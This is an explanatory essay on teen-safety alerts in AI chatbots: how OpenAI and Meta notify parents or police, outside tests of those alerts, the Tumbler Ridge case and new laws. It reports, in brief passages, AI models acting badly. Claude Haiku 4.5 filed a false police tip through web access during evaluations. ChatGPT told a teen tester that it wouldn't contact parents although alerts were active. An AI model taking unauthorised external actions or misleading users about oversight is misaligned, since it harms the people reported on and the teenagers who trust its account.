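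A teenager gets the restrictions whether or not a parent is involved, but the alerts work only between linked accounts. The teenager and the parent must both agree to the link (Fortune, 2026), and either can undo it at any time. If the teenager undoes it, OpenAI tells the parent. A girl who wants to write about cutting herself without her mother knowing can therefore unlink first, though her mother may well ask why.

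Many families will never link their accounts. Common Sense Media has concluded, mostly from experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them. The families that do link accounts are probably those where parents and children already talk about what the children do online, so the teenagers who are hiding the most may be the least likely to be covered by the alerts.

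Teenagers also have little choice about who gets the alert. They can link to only one adult, who is supposed to be a parent or guardian. A boy can't choose an aunt he trusts to stay calm, and if he has linked to a father who hits him, the alert goes to that father. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious suicide concern, but OpenAI doesn't offer it to anyone under 18.

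Children who registered as adults may get neither the restrictions nor the alerts. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI said on October 30 that it had since strengthened its age estimates.

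### How Meta's alerts differ

In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's parental supervision if their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta started with the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and planned to add other countries by the end of the year. It already alerted these parents if their teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time.

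Meta built a separate AI system to find these conversations, and employees read every chat it flags before Meta alerts a parent. If they can't tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent anyway. Meta admits this will sometimes worry parents for no reason. OpenAI also said it would rather alert than stay silent, but its reviewers look for signs of acute distress, which seems to be a stricter test. If a girl writes "I can't do this anymore" about her algebra homework and the software flags it, an uncertain reviewer at Meta would alert her mother, but one at OpenAI might not.

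Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services if a user of any age seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year. In the announcement, Meta doesn't mention alerts about threats to other people.

The table sets out the two companies' rules.

| What triggers action | Who reviews it | Who hears about it | Does the young user hear? |
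|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** serious self-harm concern, or signs of disordered eating | Specially trained reviewers | Linked parent | OpenAI doesn't say |
| **OpenAI:** permanent ban over violence | Trained staff assess flagged accounts, but the process may vary | Linked parent | Yes, by email, about the ban |
| **OpenAI:** chat ended or account suspended over violence | OpenAI doesn't specify | Linked parent, where the alerts are available | The user sees the chat end and gets a notice of any suspension |
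| **OpenAI:** imminent and credible risk to others | Investigators, with expert help in hard cases | Police | OpenAI doesn't say |
| **Meta:** possible suicide or self-harm | Employees read every flagged chat | Supervising parent | Meta doesn't say |
| **Meta:** imminent suicide risk (still in development) | Meta doesn't say | Emergency services | Meta doesn't say |

As the last column shows, Childline's counselors try to talk with a child before they pass anything on, or send the child a message soon afterwards. Neither company promises to do this, so a teenager may first learn about a self-harm alert from a parent who has received it.

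Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has dealt with young users mainly by excluding them. Its minimum age was 18 in July 2025, according to Axios. A company that bars minors has little reason to let parents link to their children's accounts, so if a 15-year-old lies about their age to get in, probably no parent would be alerted. A chatbot provided by a school could work differently, because the school controls the accounts and could have staff read flagged chats, including those about bullying. A student would be wise to ask who reads the chats before confiding in a school chatbot.

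An alert also depends on software detecting that something is wrong. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's Gemini all consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions that affect young people. All four companies have since released newer models, so those results are weak evidence of how well today's chatbots would do.

### Do the alerts arrive?

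The most thorough outside test is Common Sense Media's, published in October 2026. Its testers posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages, about half before the August launch and half after. The organization rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, to find out what triggers an alert. They played four characters in crisis, including Amara, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who asked for a plan to end her life, and Priya, 13, who asked how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit almost from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

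In the wider testing, which ran for weeks, testers received four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether her daughter had written the message ten minutes earlier or that morning.

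OpenAI objected to the test of new accounts, telling Common Sense Media that alerts can't go out until two accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, which Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* also reported. The institute stood by its findings. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

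OpenAI's objection considerably weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. The accounts linked for more than three hours should have been able to produce alerts, and none did. Common Sense Media doesn't report how many such accounts there were, so its test can't show how often alerts fail once they are active. The delay is also a problem. A father who notices something is wrong at dinner and links the accounts straight afterwards may get no alert that evening, whatever his son writes. OpenAI's help page now warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to start.

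Common Sense Media also concludes that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive chats, not on how serious a message is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a suicide plan for the first time without her parents hearing about it. But the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer, and their testers had sent hundreds of crisis messages. Software that caught only a few such messages at random would eventually have flagged these accounts too. A fairer test would send one explicit message from each of several accounts that are several weeks old and have no troubling history.

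It is technically possible to send an alert in less than three days. When Common Sense Media tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit messages of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, which has far more users and far more ways to misread them.

The institute's funding gives no obvious reason to suspect it of bias against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that it gets some of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and that OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. But Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules and sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on children and chatbots, so it isn't neutral. The details it published about its accounts and messages are more useful than its overall rating.

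We can't tell from any of this whether the alerts about violence work. All four characters were in danger from suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and Common Sense Media reports no test in which a teenager threatened someone else. OpenAI may publish figures of its own in its first Community Safety Report, which Engadget says is due in early 2027.

### What ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis

Common Sense Media also examined ChatGPT's replies to 201 messages that child psychiatrists had picked out as calling for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. After the launch, 26 percent of the replies mentioned none of these, compared with 23 percent before. The share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent.

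However, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94 percent of these replies, up from 87 percent, so at least three-quarters of the replies that lacked a crisis resource still recommended telling an adult. That isn't good enough for a girl who is about to take pills, because she may need a number she can call at once. But a trusted adult is usually a better recommendation than a crisis resource for a bullied student who isn't in immediate danger.

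The loss of follow-up questions is more worrying for bullied students, because a chatbot that doesn't ask can't find out what they have already tried. Before the teen version launched, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis messages contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. ChatGPT may also have changed in other ways between the two rounds of tests, so the teen version isn't necessarily the cause.

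The replies were about half as long as before, but on the same set of messages, their average reading level rose from about eighth grade to about tenth. A bullied 13-year-old might read the whole reply and still not understand what to do.

ChatGPT was also too quick to accept that a teenager had been joking. A tester posing as a teenager described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also replied that it had removed what the tester had said from its memory. If it did the same for a boy who had mentioned a gun and a date, it would have less information for judging the danger when he came back.

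### If the student is only being bullied

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has a rule for alerting parents when other students are hurting their child. A girl could describe months of insults, name the people responsible and say she dreads going to school, and nobody would contact her parents. If she also wrote that she wanted to die, her parents might get an alert about self-harm, but it wouldn't mention the insults.

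If Owen's mother had linked her ChatGPT account to his, she would hear nothing about the shoving or the bruises. His wish to make the two boys scared of him would count as general anger, which OpenAI excludes. If he kept writing about Kyle on the ground, ChatGPT might end the chat, and his mother might learn that it did so over a concern about violence. The message about the gun and Friday could lead to a ban, another alert and a call to the police. OpenAI's first message to her would then be about the danger her son might pose to someone else, and it would not mention that two boys had been hurting him for weeks.

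There are good reasons to leave bullying off the list. Millions of students face it every year, most of them are in no immediate danger, and many would stop confiding in a chatbot that told their parents. Childline normally keeps bullying private too, but a child can ask its counselors to tell an adult. OpenAI's help page describes no way for a teenager to request an alert, even if she wants her mother to know and can't bring herself to tell her.

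So whether an adult finds out about the bullying depends on what the chatbot persuades the student to do. In Common Sense Media's tests, when testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother or harassment at a party, ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult and often listed several options. Common Sense Media doesn't report what ChatGPT said about bullying at school, but it would probably have responded similarly. The tests can't show how many real teenagers would have followed the suggestion.

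In September 2026, ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. This may have been literally true, since the model doesn't send the alerts itself, but a teenager would take it to mean that her parents wouldn't find out. To let her decide how much to tell it, ChatGPT could have said, "I won't message your parents about being bullied, but OpenAI may alert them if it thinks you could seriously hurt yourself or someone else."

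## When should a company alert parents or police without the young user's consent?

A company should tell someone without the user's consent when it has specific reason to fear that somebody will soon be killed or badly hurt, and the chatbot can't persuade the user to get help in time. It should usually tell a parent, and contact the police only about a credible plan or an emergency. If a student is only being bullied, the company should tell nobody unless the student asks. The law in the United States and Canada mostly leaves the choice to companies. These recommendations are judgments, and nobody seems to have compared what happens under different rules.

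### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed and banned the account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the town's secondary school. She then killed herself.

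OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. In a February 26 letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the first account. O'Leary added that under its revised, more flexible rules, OpenAI would report the first account to the police if it found it today.

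OpenAI began revising those rules several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention anyone rechecking accounts the company had already banned. Reviewing recent bans for violence whenever the rules change would be a sensible precaution, and much less work than rereading every flagged chat.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for the failure to report, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Victims and their families have sued the company in California, and British Columbia filed its own lawsuit there on September 21, 2026. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. The province also claims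 that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chats, so outsiders can't easily judge how clear the danger was.

It is also hard to know what calling the police would have achieved. They had already visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again at the guns, or they might have decided that it added little to what they knew.

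The case is less relevant to bullied students than it appears from the headlines. The attacker was an adult when she killed people, though she was a minor when OpenAI decided not to report her. She had left school about four years before the attack, and the police said they had no information that anyone had bullied her there. OpenAI had no parental alerts in June 2025. Even if it had, an alert would have reached her mother only if the two had linked their accounts.

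We also can't judge from one terrible outcome where the threshold should be. We would need to know how many other users OpenAI banned for similar messages and how many of them went on to hurt somebody. If there were thousands and almost all were harmless, reporting every one would have led to thousands of needless police inquiries.

### Does an AI company have a duty to warn?

The duty to warn comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously endangers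 someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, which people often cite as a reason to call the police, the therapist had already called them, and it wasn't enough. The court held that therapists have a duty to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her directly. States have since adopted different versions of the rule. In California, a therapist can now be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

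No court has clearly extended this duty to AI companies. In TechCentral.ie, the law professor Bryan Choi explains that a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. Another law professor, Chinmayi Sharma, says that therapists are trained to assess threats and must answer to professional standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability.

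The counterargument is that OpenAI has chosen to do part of a therapist's job. It looks for dangerous users, pays trained people to read their chats and has rules for calling the police. A company that has read a threat and discussed what to do is unlike a phone company that never listened to the call. But if courts make companies liable only for dangers their staff have seen, a company could protect itself by looking less. A duty to warn would therefore work badly without some duty to look for danger, which would mean more strangers reading teenagers' chats.

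The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to tell anyone, because a judge could rule only on where to hold the trial. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia, where the witnesses, records and institutions involved are located. British Columbia's attorney general replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report.

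### Do mandated-reporter laws cover chatbots?

Laws that require reporting of suspected child abuse apply to people, usually in listed jobs such as teaching or medicine, so a chatbot probably can't be a mandated reporter. An employee who reads flagged chats might be one in states such as Texas and New Jersey, which require everyone to report. It seems untested whether this duty covers an employee in California who reads a chat written in Texas.

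Extending these laws to AI companies wouldn't help much with bullying or threats between students, because the laws mostly concern harm by parents and other caregivers.

### What Adam's Law requires

California's governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, and its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. It passed the senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

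The law's alert rule applies when a company determines that a child is in "credible and imminent" danger of suicide or self-harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The company must then do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. So a company that offers the crisis line can obey the law without telling the parent.

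If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. This clause doesn't repeat the exception for parents who might hurt the child. A company applying it to a girl who cut herself after her father beat her would have to hope that "if practicable" allows it not to tell him.

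The law has no matching rule for threats against others. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others, so a chatbot shouldn't help a student write cruel posts about a classmate. But if the student says they plan to stab that classmate, the law's crisis rules don't require the company to tell anyone.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk that the child might suffer any of the harms the bill covered, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final version sets no fixed deadline and gives companies more discretion, which probably means fewer false alarms but also allows slower alerts.

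Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT against the law and concluded that the chatbot failed on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI, which had endorsed the law, disputes the testing.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) covers violence toward others, but it isn't law yet. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), it was still before a House of Commons committee on December 5, and the committee expected to start on amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass the remaining stages in the House and the Senate. *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that after that, it could take years for every part to come into force.

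Under section 51 of the version published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person was immediately available.

That would be better than a phone number that nobody answers. It could still go wrong if a company takes "interrupt" to mean "end the conversation", because a boy who has just admitted he wants to kill someone may not call a stranger. The chatbot could instead show him the service, keep talking with him and help him work out what to say first.

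Bill C-34 wouldn't require companies to call the police, but section 58 would require them to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how often they have done so. The regulator would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), expects the bill to make it easier to bring cases against AI companies because it would set out their legal responsibilities.

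| Rule | Covers self-harm? | Covers violence toward others? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn, for therapists in many states | No | Yes | Reasonable steps to protect the victim |
| Mandated-reporter laws | No | Only child abuse or neglect | A report to the authorities |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes | No duty to alert anyone | Notice to a linked parent or a connection to a crisis line |
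| Bill C-34, not yet law | Yes | Yes | An interruption and a referral to a human crisis service |

So as things stand, a company that learns of a student's plan to attack classmates mostly has to follow its own rules.

### The case for reporting early

A company sees only the chat, so it can rarely tell how close a user is to carrying out an attack. Police can check whether there are guns in the house, a parent knows whether the user has stopped eating, and a school knows whether the user has threatened anyone before. If the company waits until the chat alone proves that an attack is imminent, none of them can combine this information with what the user wrote. At Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the guns and the mental-health crises, while OpenAI knew about the chats.

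Waiting for proof is also unrealistic, because few teenagers will name the victim, the weapon and the date. People who explain away a threat, as some classmates of real attackers did, usually have a reason that sounds sensible at the time.

Missing an attack, which can't be undone, is also much worse than making a needless phone call to a parent, which can cause an awful evening.

### The case for waiting

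Most alarms about violence will be false because attackers are so rare, and false alarms at schools have already harmed children. Many American schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. In *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025), the Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

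The software had correctly found violent words, but anyone who read the whole conversation and asked the girl about it could have learned that she was responding to teasing. Tennessee also required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little opportunity for the questions a threat assessment team would ask. The head of Gaggle, which makes the software, told the Associated Press that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

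In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the schools about 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials decided that almost two-thirds were nothing to worry about, including more than 200 triggered by homework. That left about one in three that merited concern, a much higher share than a detector of future attackers could achieve, because Gaggle also looks for common problems such as self-harm. Educators told the Associated Press that the technology had saved lives, and some of the remaining alerts may well have helped a child in danger.

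Companies outside schools can set off the same chain of events. The Associated Press also reported that a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and the police arrested her at school within hours. We can't tell from individual stories how often this happens. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, found in *Hidden Harms* (2022) that 44 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of it. Several teachers may have had the same student in mind, and some of the contacts may have been justified.

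Monitoring can also make young people say less. In an earlier survey by the same group, *Online and Observed* (2021), 58 percent of students agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew they were being monitored online, and 80 percent were more careful about what they searched for. Students may exaggerate these effects, and hiding a political opinion from a teacher is different from hiding a plan to hurt someone. But the results fit Ford and colleagues' finding that fewer teenagers would return to a doctor who admitted that confidentiality had limits.

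If a boy stops writing about revenge because he has heard of an arrest, the company gets no warning and the chatbot can't try to talk him out of it. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can count the conversations that never took place. But it shouldn't be overstated, since Childline publishes its exceptions to confidentiality and still holds more than 170,000 counseling sessions a year.

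Sharma warns that monitoring tools could falsely flag minority users more often because of biases in their training data. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the "crisis intervention services" in the Canadian bill could include the police. This is possible because the bill doesn't define the term, but the service must let the user talk to a person, which sounds more like a helpline.

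If companies respond only to the risk of being sued, they will call the police far more often than is good for teenagers. A family can sue OpenAI over an attack the company failed to report, and the damages could be enormous. But a boy who spends a night in a cell because the company reported song lyrics has a much weaker case and probably no lawyer.

### Why the threshold depends on who is told

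The two sides often argue as though there were one threshold, but a company can set a low one for telling a parent and a higher one for telling the police. A simple formula shows why. Let *B* be the harm an attack would do, *C* the harm of a needless report, and *q* the chance that a report prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened. Reporting does more good than harm if the probability of an attack is greater than:

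C ÷ (C + q × B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does as much harm as 1,000 needless police visits, and that a visit would prevent one attack in four. Calling the police would then do more good than harm on average if the chance of an attack were above 1 ÷ (1 + 250), or one in 251. If a needless call to a parent does a tenth as much harm as a needless police visit, and a call is half as likely as a visit to prevent an attack, the threshold for telling a parent is about one in 1,250.

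About one in 370 of the Florida threat cases ended in a serious injury. With the invented values, a typical threat of that kind would justify telling a parent but not the police. If each needless police visit did twice as much harm because it also scared other teenagers into silence, the chance of serious injury needed to justify calling the police would rise to one in 126.

Nobody has measured *C* or *q*, and no reviewer can tell a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-500 risk by reading a chat, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two people could agree completely about how dangerous the boy is but disagree about reporting him to the police early, because one thinks officers usually handle teenagers gently and the other has seen officers treat them harshly.

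In practice, companies have to use signs in the conversation as a rough substitute for probabilities. If a user expresses only anger, even at a named bully, the chatbot should just ask questions. If the user says they intend to seriously hurt someone, and doesn't take it back or convincingly explain it, the company should alert a trained reviewer and normally a parent. It should alert the police if there is a plan, even an incomplete one, with signs of preparation, or if an attack may be about to happen.

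### Why the chatbot shouldn't contact the police itself

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

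The tip, which came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, shows that a model with web access can send false information to the police without anyone at the company noticing for weeks. Claude wasn't reporting a teenager who had confided in it, so the incident can't show how well a model would judge a threat.

If a chatbot could call the police, bullies could also use it against their victims. If the boys who shove Owen got hold of his unlocked phone, they could type a threat in his name and have police sent to his home that evening. A human reviewer could notice that the writing had suddenly changed, or that the message was sent during a chemistry lesson. Bullies might fool the reviewer too, but that would be harder than fooling the chatbot alone.

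Police who get a report also need someone to question about what came before the threat, whether the user took it back and how sure the company is. A named employee can answer, admit a mistake and explain it later in court. A model that misreads a certain kind of joke could repeat the mistake in thousands of chats before anyone corrects it, while a human reviewer's misreading would harm only a few users.

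The chatbot should flag the conversation and urge the user to call for help, and a human reviewer should decide whether to alert parents or police. This works only if reviewers are on duty at night and on weekends and read urgent cases within minutes.

### Parent, school, crisis service or police?

Each possible recipient can do something the others can't:

| Recipient | What they can do | What can go wrong |
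|---|---|---|
| Parent | Stay with the child, lock up a gun, arrange care | The parent is violent, doesn't see the alert or doesn't believe it |
| School threat assessment team | Talk to both sides and deal with the bullying | The school is closed, or it suspends the student and leaves the bullies alone |
| Crisis service | Talk to the user immediately and help plan the next few hours | The user hangs up, and the service can't remove a weapon |
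| Police | Go to the house at night, warn a victim, take a weapon | An arrest, a frightening visit, or officers who see no danger and leave |

The company should usually alert a parent first because most dangers to a young person, and most guns, are at home. It can also tell the parent about the bullying, which current alerts leave out. But before sending anything, the company has to check the conversation for signs that the parent is dangerous. Adam's Law recognizes this risk, at least for imminent self-harm. If the parent isn't safe, a crisis service is a better choice, and in an emergency the company should call the police and warn them about the parent.

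The school team is the only recipient whose ordinary job includes dealing with the bullies, but it is also the hardest for a company to reach. OpenAI and Meta don't list schools among the people they alert, and the companies may not know which school a user attends. A report could also damage a student's reputation with adults he sees every day, such as a coach whose son is one of the bullies. In most cases, it makes more sense for a parent or another trusted adult to go to the school with the student. If he has threatened to attack the school, the police can involve the school immediately.

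Referring the young person to a crisis service is the gentlest choice because he can speak for himself and the company doesn't have to reveal his name. Staff there may still call the police, as Kids Helpline does when someone is at imminent risk. The company shouldn't treat the case as closed just because it showed him a button to contact the service. If he doesn't press it and the danger is serious, the company needs to tell someone else.

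When Owen writes that there is a gun in the closet and that nothing will matter after Friday, the company should contact both his parents and the police. The gun belongs to his father, who can probably remove it fastest but may be at work with his phone off. The company should send the threat and the messages around it, including those about the shoving and the bruises, so the officers know that they might be visiting a boy who wants to die and that two other boys have been hurting him.

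### Could an independent body receive the reports?

Some people propose an independent body that would set reporting rules, assess threats and manage data sharing without revealing users' identities, TechCentral.ie reports. In one version, a company would send the body a conversation without the user's name, and would identify the user only if trained assessors there found a serious danger.

Unlike a single company, such a body could notice that a user banned by one company was making the same threats to another company's chatbot. It would have no product to protect and less reason to fear a lawsuit, so it could judge borderline cases more calmly. It could also find out how its cases ended and publish how many were false alarms, information that is missing from the debate about Tumbler Ridge.

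The United States already has a similar system for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), found that the system was valuable but that the police were overwhelmed. Many reports lacked important information, and officers struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger.

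A body that assessed violent threats would probably have a harder job than one that assessed abusive images. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, whereas "I'm going to kill him" may be a crime, a song lyric or a complaint about a brother. If companies could avoid blame by forwarding everything, the assessors would be overwhelmed with harmless remarks. The body would also store many teenagers' most sensitive messages, which hackers would want to steal and governments might want to search for other purposes. Its review would also add a step in emergencies, when minutes matter.

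The proposal is still worth trying on a small scale. A trial could cover only cases that a company's own reviewers found difficult, leave emergencies to the police, and delete harmless cases quickly. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission wouldn't review individual cases, since its role would be to receive statistics and issue guidelines. But those statistics could help show whether a body to review cases is needed.

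### What the young user should be told

Young users should know before they confide in a chatbot that the company may tell someone. Adam's Law will require companies to give children with linked accounts clear, age-appropriate notice that a parent may hear about risks to their safety or well-being. This requirement doesn't cover children without linked accounts, whose chats may still reach the police. Bill C-34 would require companies to publish guidelines on how they handle emergencies, but few 13-year-olds would read them.

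A notice when the account is created is easy to forget by the time it matters. The chatbot should repeat it when a conversation becomes serious, in a sentence or two:

> You can tell me you're angry or that you hate someone. If it sounds like you or someone else could get badly hurt, people at the company may read this and tell a parent or the police.

If a chatbot warns users that the company may alert parents or police, some dangerous users will stop talking and keep their plans to themselves. This is the best argument against the warning. But a harmless student is better off learning about the rule from the chatbot than from a police officer at his door, and he can then choose to tell an aunt what he was going to say before he tells the chatbot.

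Before alerting anyone, the company should normally tell the young person and ask which adult could help. For imminent self-harm, Adam's Law will require companies to tell a child when they notify a parent. There should be an exception when the news could cause harm. A boy who is alone with a gun might use it if he learns that the police are coming, so the company should wait to tell him until he is safe.

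The Canadian bill is less helpful on telling users about police reports. When a social media company tells a user what it has done about a post, the bill would forbid it from mentioning that it also reported the post to the police. The chatbot sections don't contain the same ban. Secrecy can make sense during an investigation, but a permanent ban would leave a harmless teenager guessing how the police got his message.

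Afterwards, the young person should learn what the company sent, who received it and how to correct it. If the alarm was false, the company should say so to everyone it contacted, restore the account if it closed it, and make sure the mistake doesn't count against him the next time he is angry. A message to Owen might read:

> We told your parents and the police about your message on Tuesday because we were worried that you or someone else could be killed. We also told them what you said about the boys who are hurting you. You can see what we sent and tell us if we got something wrong.

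The chatbot should then ask him whether anyone has done something about the boys.
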